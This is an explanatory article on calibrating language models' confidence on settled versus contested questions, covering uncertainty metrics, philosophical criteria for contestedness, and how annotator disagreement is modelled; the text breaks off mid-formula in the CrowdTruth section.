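# Training AI models to express calibrated uncertainty on contested questions

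## False confidence on contested questions, and how uncertainty is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to sound equally confident whether the evidence is strong or weak. Researchers call a model calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. This definition suits trivia and arithmetic, where someone can check the answer. It works less well for contested questions, meaning those on which informed people still disagree after considering the evidence and arguments. Since the 2010s, some researchers have tried to train models to express uncertainty on such questions. Many of them treat disagreement among annotators, the people who label or compare items to produce training data, as information to keep instead of averaging it out. The difficulty is doing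 this without making models less confident on settled questions, meaning those that can be answered from the available evidence, even if some people reject the answer.

### Three questions for a chatbot

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, whether a moderate minimum wage reduces employment, and whether abortion should be legal.

The question of whether vaccines cause autism is settled. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee drew on 31 studies published from 2010 to August 2025 and found no evidence of a causal link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. The committee had repeatedly reached the same conclusion between 2002 and 2012, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). Yet in a poll of 2,480 US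 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 26% thought it definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism", and only 33% thought it definitely false. President Trump has publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, although his health secretary's own research has yet to produce evidence of a link (Seitz and Armour, 2026, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*).

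A good answer to whether the measles vaccine causes autism is a plain no. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test in which ChatGPT gave that answer, citing the best available evidence. Replying that scientists are still debating the matter would express false doubt. In an earlier trial that KFF published, a single user found that chatbots sometimes called a false health claim complicated instead of false. A chatbot would show false confidence if it went further and said the vaccine has no side effects, since the vaccine can cause fever and, rarely, febrile seizures.

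Economists know what kind of evidence would show whether minimum wages reduce employment, but their studies keep producing different estimates. In theory, a wage floor leads employers in a competitive labour market to hire fewer people, but it can raise employment where employers have the power to hold wages down (monopsony), according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages*. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected 72 published estimates of how a group's employment changes when a minimum wage raises that group's average pay. The median was −0.13, meaning that a 10% rise in the group's pay goes with a 1.3% fall in its employment. Among the 21 studies of broad groups of low-wage workers, the median was 0.02, which is close to zero. But 29% of the published studies found effects of −0.4 or lower, which Dube and Zipperer class as medium or large.

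A University of Chicago panel of prominent economists divided along similar lines in 2015, when asked about raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2020. Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* reports that 26% expected substantially lower employment among low-wage workers and 24% disagreed, and Chicago Booth puts the uncertain share at nearly 40%. A chatbot would show false confidence by answering either "yes, minimum wages destroy jobs" or "no, research has refuted that". Answering "nobody knows" would show false doubt, because the studies suggest that some outcomes are less likely than others, and only a minority of them find large job losses.

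Research cannot settle whether abortion is morally acceptable, because people who agree on every medical and legal fact can still disagree about the moral standing of the fetus and how to weigh it against a pregnant woman's control of her own body. A chatbot that answers with a bare yes or no presents a value judgement as a finding. False doubt is harder to spot on this question, but it occurs when the chatbot is also vague about the facts, such as what the law in a given country permits.

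Both faults can turn up in one answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots in February 2025 and rated half of the answers problematic. The tone was confident throughout, with few caveats. Yet the audit also found "hedging language that provided false balance", as quoted in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "some argue", and false balance means presenting a settled question as if its sides had comparable support. The 50% figure is a poor guide to current models because the chatbots are almost two years old and the researchers wrote their prompts to push them towards misinformation. Even with those prompts, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer.

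### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one. For a one-word answer to the vaccine question, a model might assign 0.98 to "No" and 0.01 to "Yes". A model that assigns only 0.55 to "No" will still produce that answer more often than not, and a reader who sees only the word drawn can't tell the two cases apart.

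Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading its probabilities directly, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or asking the model for a percentage. The results can differ between methods and can be affected by factors unrelated to the evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six open-weight models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. On school mathematics problems, the models' stated percentages were about 10 points higher on average for answers presented as their own, and the probability they assigned to the answer being true was almost 20 points higher. The gap in stated percentages was under 2 points for three of the six models, so a large gap is not inherent to the technology.

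Training shapes these probabilities in stages. First the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and where that text contains several answers to one question, the model learns to spread its probability among them. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually starting with fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Training the assistant on the reward model's scores tends to concentrate probability on a few favoured answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with a check against a known solution, as in mathematics or programming. If that check gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess never scores worse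 than "I don't know". The minimum wage question has no known solution, so this form of RLVR cannot train on it.

### Measuring spread and error

Suppose that ten annotators judge whether an online comment is toxic, and six say yes, giving a vote distribution of 0.6 and 0.4. Developers commonly keep only the majority choice, called a hard label, and train the model as though all ten had said "toxic". A soft label keeps the full distribution. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that hard labels force models into false confidence on ambiguous items, and they use formulas that make this claim precise.

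Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If p_c is the share of votes for answer c, then

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

with the result in bits. The six-to-four split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two answers. A unanimous item has an entropy of 0.

Cross-entropy compares the votes p with the model's probabilities q, and is the usual quantity that training tries to reduce:

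H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log₂ q_c = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the votes, and no model can lower it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is Σ p_c log₂(p_c / q_c). It is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people chose approaches zero.

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When there are more than two possible answers, researchers add up the squared gaps for each answer. Lower scores are better. If a model gives 60% on the split comment and is scored against each of the ten votes, its average score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. No other probability scores lower on that item. On a unanimous item, a model that gives 100% gets the best possible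 score, 0.

Here is how two models do on the two items, one giving 60% to the majority answer and the other 99%:

| Votes | Model's probability for majority answer | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Brier score against all votes | Brier score against majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 6 to 4 | 99% | 2.67 | 1.70 | 0.39 | 0.0001 |
| Unanimous | 60% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
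| Unanimous | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

On the split item, the model that gives 60% scores better than the falsely confident model when both are scored against all ten votes, but much worse when they are scored against the majority label. A developer who evaluates only on majority labels will therefore pick the wrong model.

Calibration error applies to many answers at once. The researcher sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

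ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The initials stand for expected calibration error. If a model gives 90% on 100 answers and 70 are right, its error is 0.20. The measure has a blind spot, though. A model that gives 50% on every yes-or-no question and is right half the time has perfect calibration and is useless.

Measuring calibration error against hard labels can also penalise a model for reflecting disagreement among annotators. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments. The classifier that came closest to the annotators' votes had a calibration error of 0.19 against the majority label, compared with 0.06 for a plain classifier trained on hard labels. Inoshita and Ueno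 attribute the higher error to the first classifier's fidelity to the votes.

The alternative is to measure calibration against the vote shares. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) did this for a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments. When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of human raters had called it toxic. Its overall calibration error was 0.25. Yadav also tested 14 recent general-purpose models on just 56 comments, and their errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. That is too few comments to rank the models reliably, but the spread suggests that this kind of overconfidence varies a good deal between current models.

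### Doubt, disagreement and ambiguity

A confidence figure of 60% might reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, disagreement among people, or an ambiguous question, and each has a different remedy.

More knowledge would resolve a model's uncertainty about the date of an obscure battle, but not a split vote on whether a joke is toxic, which, as Yadav points out, reflects a clash of values and not a 50% chance of error. A model's confidence also doesn't reliably reveal such splits. The moderation model's confidence had almost no correlation with disagreement among raters (−0.04), and it was often highest on the sarcastic or coded comments that divided them. Classifiers built specifically to detect toxicity did better. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that small models scoring student work were somewhat less confident when human scorers disagreed. Claude Haiku's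 average stated confidence fell from 0.91 when the scorers were unanimous to 0.83 when they split, and GPT Nano's fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Gemini Lite's fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, too small a drop to alert a teacher to the disagreement.

People who give opposite answers to an ambiguous question may agree about the facts. "Does a moderate minimum wage reduce employment?" doesn't specify how high a moderate wage is, whose jobs count, or how large a loss qualifies as a reduction. In the 2015 poll published by the Kent Clark Center, the economist Daron Acemoglu commented that low minimum wages have no significant negative effect on employment but that higher ones likely do. In a later poll on the center's site, the panel responded to the statement that a $15 federal minimum wage "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states". Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley called the statement "Not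 well worded" and said her answer depended on whether it included "substantially". A chatbot should ask what the user means or answer each reading separately, because a single percentage would hide the ambiguity.

Statistics can partly separate a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the data. Inoshita and Ueno use a standard method that compares many versions of one classifier. Suppose every version gives 50% to each of two labels. The average prediction and each version's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the uncertainty appears to come from the data. If instead half the versions give 99% to one label and half give 99% to the other, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The difference of 0.92 bits measures how much the versions disagree, which researchers take as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. They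 call this part epistemic uncertainty and the part that comes from the data aleatoric uncertainty. However, the method cannot separate disagreement from ambiguity, because annotators can split six to four either when they hold different values or when they read the sentence differently.

### Two ways to go wrong

Training can make a model overconfident on contested questions, so that it assigns 99% to an answer when opinion is split six to four. It can also leave a model assigning only 60% to a settled answer. Efforts to prevent the first error can cause the second, because entropy-raising training (any training that rewards a model for spreading its probability or softening its claims) may affect every kind of question, not only contested ones.

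How badly blanket doubt performs depends on the mix of questions and on the measure. On a mixture of the two items in the table, a model that always gives 99% and one that always gives 60% do equally badly by KL divergence when about 30% of the items are split. By the Brier score against all votes, they do equally badly when about 51% are split. Below those shares, blanket doubt is the worse policy, and split questions probably make up a much smaller share of what people ask a chatbot to look up.

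People can disagree about settled questions, as the vaccine poll shows, but this arithmetic treats those questions as unanimous. Those who gave KFF an answer split roughly 27 to 73, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits, close to that of the six-to-four split. A model trained to match the American public would have zero KL divergence from the votes but would still be wrong, because it would put the chance that MMR vaccines are proven to cause autism at more than one in four.

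## What makes a question contested

Because vote counts can make a settled question look open, developers need another test for which questions are contested. Philosophers of education have argued about such tests since the 1970s, because teachers face a similar decision. Teachers can try to persuade students that a claim is true or false, or help them understand it without steering them towards a verdict. The philosopher Michael Hand calls these approaches directive and non-directive teaching, and thinks the first suits settled questions and the second contested ones. He and others have debated three criteria for telling the two kinds of question apart: behavioural, epistemic and political.

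### Counting disagreement

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is contested if a number of people disagree about the answer. According to Bertucio's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016), Charles Bailey advanced this view in 1971. Its advantage is that nobody has to judge whose reasons are good, so a pollster can apply it, as can a developer who has only annotators' votes.

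The behavioural criterion treats too many questions as contested. Hand argues in a 2007 article, summarised in Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), that teachers should not leave the shape of the earth open, even though some people think it is flat. Bertucio mentions a California school assignment that asked eighth-graders whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. The criterion would permit this assignment because Holocaust deniers exist. Hand also thinks the criterion wrongly teaches students that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief.

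Requiring a minimum share of dissenters would exclude the flat earth from the contested questions, but any threshold high enough to exclude the vaccine claim in KFF's poll would also exclude economists' dispute over a $15 minimum wage. The share of Americans who accepted the vaccine claim was slightly larger than the share of Chicago economists who rejected the prediction that the wage would cause substantial job losses. Counting only informed people works better, but deciding who is informed requires a judgement about evidence.

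### Judging the reasons

Robert Dearden's epistemic criterion, proposed in 1981, counts a question as contested if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". He used "reason" to mean the knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed at a given time, so a contested question can later become settled. For example, people could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon, but many of those questions are now settled.

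*When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) reconstructs and rejects two arguments Hand has made for this criterion. One is that students who see a teacher stay neutral on a claim with decisive evidence will conclude that evidence doesn't determine what to believe. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith reply that a teacher who sets a maths problem without giving the answer doesn't create this impression, since students understand that they are meant to work it out. Tillson accepts this reply. It is weaker for chatbots, because someone who asks whether a vaccine causes autism usually wants the answer, not an exercise.

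Hand also argues that when the evidence for a claim isn't decisive, a teacher can get students to believe it only by non-rational means, which amounts to indoctrination. Tillson objects that reasons can be good enough to make a belief rational without making its denial irrational. A teacher could present those reasons honestly and persuade some of the class.

Tillson still applies the criterion to what he calls momentous propositions, those on which being wrong or uninformed has serious consequences. His example is a smoker with lung cancer whose doctor knew that smoking causes cancer but never mentioned it because the patient never asked. Tillson thinks people who know such things have a duty to tell others. He also thinks teachers should wait for experts to agree before teaching a claim as true, since most teachers rely on other people's expertise. His reasoning seems a sounder basis for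 chatbots than Hand's arguments, because it rests on what happens to people who get a wrong or vague answer.

The most serious objection is that people also disagree about which views are reasonable. Bertucio, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, argues that the sides in modern moral debates start from different premises and share no standard for comparing them. If so, someone who calls a moral view contrary to reason is only expressing a preference. In practice, the majority of educators, or the loudest, would decide which views count as reasonable, and the epistemic criterion would become the behavioural one. Dearden's definition of reason as the standards of the day also means that a society with poor moral standards can declare its own prejudices settled.

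Hand replies that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including on which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to believe, given the disputes over abortion, euthanasia and torture. But lasting disagreement about abortion is consistent with the criterion, under which abortion counts as contested. Cases are harder when one side regards the question as closed and the other doesn't, as with one in Hand's 2007 article. He examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Many religious believers would reject both the conclusion and the claim that the question is closed.

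Dearden acknowledged this difficulty, writing that serious people can disagree about whether a matter is controversial, though in many cases they don't. That seems about right. The objection is strong for some moral questions, but it gives little reason to treat the link between vaccines and autism as contested, since the sides can at least look at the same studies. Philosophers still disagree about the test. Cooling (2014), in *The Epistemic Criterion*, charged Hand with over-confidence in it, and Hand (2026), in *Revisited*, still defended it.

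### Looking to public values

Under the political criterion, a moral question is contested if the state's public values, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither support nor count against an answer. This criterion is appealing because people with very different religions and moralities share public institutions. If a school takes sides only on questions that basic rights settle, it does not impose one group's morality on the rest.

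Hand's counterexample is healthy eating. No particular diet follows from basic rights, and the state shouldn't force people to eat vegetables, but schools rightly encourage students to eat well. He argues that the criterion is a sensible limit on coercion and that persuading students with good reasons isn't coercion. Public reason liberals, who think state action needs a justification that reasonable citizens can accept, would still limit public schools to teaching what such citizens can accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, answers that this position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them.

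Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied how American high schools teach politics. Their *Excerpts from The Political Classroom* uses a political test, which counts an issue as controversial when it is actively disputed in public life, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. They favour this test because they think students need practice with the decisions they will face as citizens.

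These two political tests can give opposite results. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (Jordan, 2021) describes how a teacher, Joel Kushner, asked his students to debate whether US military intelligence should use torture. Torture was a live political issue, since the Bush administration's defenders argued that it saved lives, but it also conflicts with respect for human dignity, a core democratic value. Kushner later realised that his choice of materials had steered the class towards rejecting torture. Hess and McAvoy thought he was wrong to steer them after presenting the question as open.

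If political traction decides which questions count as open, a party can open any question by disputing it, whatever the evidence. Companies and campaigners can do the same by manufacturing doubt. Hess and McAvoy separate empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what to do, and would have teachers rely on experts for the empirical ones. This deals with the problem, but it draws on the epistemic criterion.

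### Six questions compared

Here are the results for six questions. The political criterion has two columns because its two versions differ.

| Question | Do people disagree? | Are contrary views reasonable? | Do public values leave it open? | Is it a live political issue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | No | Yes, rights are silent on causes | Yes |
| Have humans caused recent global warming? | Yes | No | Yes, rights are silent on causes | Yes |
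| Should the government tax carbon emissions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a moderate minimum wage reduce employment? | Yes | Yes, though not every view | Yes, rights are silent on causes | Yes |
| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes, in many countries |
| Is this borderline joke sexist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they condemn sexism | Rarely |

The first column doesn't help, because people disagree about all six. Public values don't separate good factual claims from bad ones either. Hand describes that test as one for moral questions, and a developer who used it on everything would class every fact of biology as contested. Using political traction as the test would wrongly treat the vaccine question as open and exclude the joke, which is unlikely to decide an election or court case.

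Only the epistemic criterion distinguishes the vaccine question, on which the evidence points one way, from the minimum wage question, on which the evidence is mixed. Even on the minimum wage, the criterion doesn't make every claim contested. It would be unreasonable to claim that no published study finds job losses, or that every study does.

The carbon tax, by contrast, is contested because people who accept the same forecasts of warming can still disagree about how much today's drivers should pay to protect people who aren't born yet. *Teaching about Terrorism* (2023) describes this pattern, in which people with different values build opposing arguments from shared facts. More climate research would narrow the range of forecasts but wouldn't end the disagreement.

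On one definition, a question is contested if informed people still disagree about it. This definition combines two of the tests, since it counts disagreement, as the behavioural criterion does, but only among people who have considered the evidence and arguments. A developer can look at how these people divide without having to rule on every argument. However, the result depends heavily on which people the developer chooses, and a group of experts can agree and still be wrong.

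### Disputes over a word

People can agree on what a comedian said, what she meant and who took offence, and still disagree about whether the joke was sexist. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain why arguments over words such as "art" and "democracy" never end even though both sides have respectable reasons.

W. B. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. The team that plays best holds the title of champions. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin, and each has supporters who call it the true champions. The supporters know that other people judge by different standards, and they keep trying to persuade those people.

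Gallie set five conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their standards.

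"Fair" meets these conditions well. A fair tax might be one that treats everyone alike, one that asks more of the rich or one that lets people keep what they earn, and most people would give each of these considerations some weight. "Sexist" fits less well because it condemns rather than praises, although treating men and women as equals is the kind of achievement Gallie had in mind. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, finds the same pattern in medical education, where teachers use evidence to argue about what "competence" means but rarely come to agree.

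Gallie considered an objection to his own account, that the supporters may only be confused. If one group means the best fast bowlers and another means the best straight bowlers, they have two concepts and nothing to argue about. He replied that they share one concept as long as every team's style descends from the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that everyone accepts as showing how to play. They disagree about which of its features matter most. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) develops this into the view that such disputes are about who owns a historical tradition.

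"Sexist" may not have an exemplar in this sense, though clear cases that everyone condemns, such as refusing to hire women, might serve as one. To find out why annotators disagree, a researcher could ask them separately whether the joke relies on a stereotype, whether the comedian meant to demean women, and whether it would make women in the audience feel unwelcome. If annotators agree on all three answers and then see no point in arguing about the label, they were merely using the word in two senses. If they keep arguing about which of the three matters most, Gallie's account fits. A split vote on the original question can't distinguish these cases. Annotators who work alone may also never learn what standards the others apply, so Gallie's fifth condition may not hold.

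### One topic, many claims

In a 2017 interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess used climate change as an example of a mixed topic. Whether it is happening and whether humans are causing it are settled empirical questions, but what governments should do about it is an open policy question. Students get a false picture of the evidence if they are asked to debate the settled questions, and of the political disagreement if they hear only one answer to the policy question.

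The other questions in the table also divide into settled and contested claims. It is settled that MMR vaccines don't cause autism and that they can cause fever. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children is a contested policy question. The moral status of a fetus is contested, but a chatbot can look up the number of weeks at which abortion becomes illegal in a given country. Developers therefore need to apply the label "contested" to claims rather than topics. Labeling the whole topic of vaccines "contested" would train a model to hedge on whether they cause autism, and labeling it "settled" would train the model to present an opinion on school vaccination rules as fact.

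Some tests of language models are organised by topic. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 topics on which people differ because of ethics or personal preference, with 12 to 38 questions on each. It scores ten models on how far their answers are from neutral, counting refusals as neutral, and on whether their answers within a two-sided topic lean the same way. The neutrality score is reasonable for the paper's question about whether political correctness has gone too far, but it would penalise a correct answer to a question about the cause of global warming.

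The consistency score is open to doubt even on contested topics, because a person can answer different questions about the same topic in opposite directions without being inconsistent. For example, someone can support legal surrogacy and also think that a surrogate should be free to change her mind and keep the child.

### Degrees, countries and dates

Questions can be more or less contested. U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises a scheme by the philosopher Emily Robertson in which the most controversial disputes meet four conditions, including that they are persistent and emotional, and that they involve matters of public concern. Disputes between experts and a large part of the public meet three of the four, and disputes that only experts care about meet two. On this scheme, the vaccine question is quite controversial, and a technical quarrel among economists is less so. The scheme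 therefore measures something different from whether the answer is known.

To measure how controversial people find different topics, Sznajder and colleagues (2019) had at least ten annotators judge whether people were likely to argue about each of 3,561 Wikipedia topics. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the results. "Snow leopard", "theater" and "copyright" were rated non-controversial, "Feminism" and "Pornography" were rated controversial, and "Jehovah" and the 1956 Winter Olympics were in between.

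These ratings are useful evidence that controversy comes in degrees, but they concern whether people argue, not whether they have good reason to. They also show that rating a whole topic can miss disputes within it. People disagree strongly about how long copyright should last, for example, even though the topic may sound dull. The annotators' agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often differed even on what people argue about.

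Seckin and colleagues trained a small language model on the ratings and used it to score Reddit posts from 0 to 1. On topics it hadn't seen, its scores correlated at 0.76 with the annotators' ratings. Scores varied widely within political forums, which Seckin and colleagues take as a sign that the model responds to more than the topic. The spread could partly be due to each forum covering many topics, but they also give examples in which rewording a post affects whether it provokes controversy.

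A single score per topic also hides differences between countries. France made abortion a constitutional freedom in 2024, two years after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. By the public-values test, the legality of abortion became more settled in France and more open in the United States, although the moral arguments were the same in both. The country shouldn't matter for factual claims. Vaccines don't cause autism, even in places where many people believe they do.

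Under all three criteria, whether a question is contested can change over time. Hess and McAvoy call some issues "in the tip", meaning that they are moving from open to settled or back. Their example in 2015 was same-sex marriage. Russell (2017), reviewing their book, wrote that some teachers might stop holding debates on it because the Supreme Court had ruled, while others might still see it as open because opponents hadn't given up. Bertucio points out that those opponents see declaring the question closed as part of the dispute.

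Settled questions can also become contested again. Hess said in 2017 that Americans were again debating many questions that she had thought were settled. A model should become less certain if new evidence has reopened the debate. If the only cause is that a politician has taken up an old claim, the model should report that the claim has become a political issue and answer the factual question as before.

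## Why annotators disagree, and how CrowdTruth measures it

When six annotators call a comment toxic and four don't, the four may have made a mistake, or people may reasonably judge the comment either way. The votes on that comment alone don't show which explanation is right, but the same annotators' votes on other items give some clues. Some methods use those votes to infer one correct label for each item. Others, including CrowdTruth, use them to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the item, the annotators or the choice of labels.

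### Disagreement as error

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the right entry. Their model assumes that each patient belongs to one true category and that each doctor has fixed error rates, such as a 10% chance of recording category 2 when the truth is category 1. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. The probability that a patient belongs to category k is then proportional to

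π_k × Π_j θ_j(y_j | k)

where π_k is the share of patients in category k, y_j is doctor j's rating, and θ_j(y_j | k) is the chance that doctor j gives this rating to a patient in category k. The symbol Π_j means that the chances for all the doctors are multiplied together.

Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common and each annotator is right 80% of the time. Each vote for "toxic" multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. A six-to-four split therefore gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the comment is toxic. More votes make the result more certain even if the split stays the same. If 100 annotators who are right only 60% of the time split sixty to forty, the odds are 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000 to 1.

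This calculation is correct if there is one right answer and the annotators make their errors independently. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For about 40 of the patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 1. That is useful if a patient's category is a medical fact that the anaesthetists are trying to find. But if the question is whether a joke is sexist, the same calculation could give false confidence in one answer when annotators have a lasting disagreement. Pullin and colleagues say the goal is to estimate the true class only as far as it is "meaningful and well-defined".

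### Disagreement as information

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that annotation projects wrongly assume that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. Most of their examples come from medical relation extraction, in which annotators read a sentence and choose the relation it expresses between two medical terms.

When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The annotators split on this one, mainly between "treats" and "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't quite say so. Aroyo and Welty would therefore give it less weight in training than the clear sentence.

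Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the labels. Annotators split between "cause" and "side effect" when they read that patients given gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis. The two relations have different definitions, but even experts couldn't tell which one a sentence expressed.

Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. That seems wrong, but their method doesn't depend on it. Readers' votes are direct evidence of whether a sentence says that antibiotics treat typhus, because that depends on how people read English, but whether the treatment works depends on what antibiotics do to the bacteria. In another of their examples, medical experts marked a sentence as saying that haemophilia causes a joint disease because they knew that it does, although the sentence mentioned only a "relationship" between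 the two. Lay annotators read the sentence more literally and were right about what it said.

### Where disagreement comes from

Some annotators are careless. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) recruited crowd workers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. About 40% of the applicants failed a test of five easy examples.

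Vague guidelines also cause disagreement, but stricter ones can produce agreement without improving the labels. Aroyo and Welty describe a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". The guidelines for one dataset required annotators to mark her as located in the capital, although a natural reading is that she had left it.

Annotators may disagree because the text is ambiguous, as with the sentence about DDT, or because they lack context. Someone who sees one comment from a long thread may not be able to tell whether it is an insult or a joke between friends. Annotators also disagree because their values differ, for example about whether a joke is sexist.

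If annotators disagreed only out of carelessness, extra ratings would gather around one answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* by asking 50 crowd workers per sentence pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

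For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as a single curve. In one pair, for example, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. But most pairs had a single cluster, so one label would often have been a fair summary.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether more context would reduce disagreement, by showing workers single words, full sentences or whole paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of this increase could be noise, because longer texts are more tiring to read. But the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words, and random noise shouldn't have that effect. Missing context may still matter more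 for online comments, where an earlier message can reveal that the writer was joking.

Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes on each of the 4,645 items in their ChaosNLI dataset. For two of its three parts, they chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the items in one part and 32% in the other. Five votes are too few to find the majority reliably on close items, although the items that changed made up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from.

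Some of the original disagreement disappeared with more votes. Three of five annotators had said a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said this didn't follow. Other splits persisted, such as whether a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety". Fifty annotators said this was definitely correct, and 50 said it was neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect.

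To test whether such splits were stable, Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of workers for another 100 votes on 200 items from each part. The average KL divergence between the two groups' votes was about 0.04 in every part, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for a baseline that gave each label the same probability. So another crowd recruited and instructed in the same way would probably split similarly.

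Disagreement can be stable even when it comes from a mistake that several annotators share. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a task about sentences such as "she began the book", which don't state the activity. Annotators disagreed because some found it hard to imagine a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. Repeating KFF's vaccine poll would probably also produce much the same split.

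### How CrowdTruth scores a vote

CrowdTruth looks for patterns across many items. If an item is unclear, even good workers will disagree about it. A careless worker will disagree with others on most items, and an unclear label will cause trouble wherever it appears. The calculation begins with the votes on one item:

1. Each worker's answer becomes a list of ones and zeros, called an annotation vector, with a one for every label that the worker chose. The medical task has 14 labels, including "other" and "none", and workers can choose several.
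2. Adding up the workers' vectors gives the item's vector, which shows how many people chose each label.
3. The score for a label is the cosine of the angle between the item's vector and a vector in which only that label has votes. A score of 1 means that nobody chose anything else.

If V(a) is the number of votes for label a, the score is

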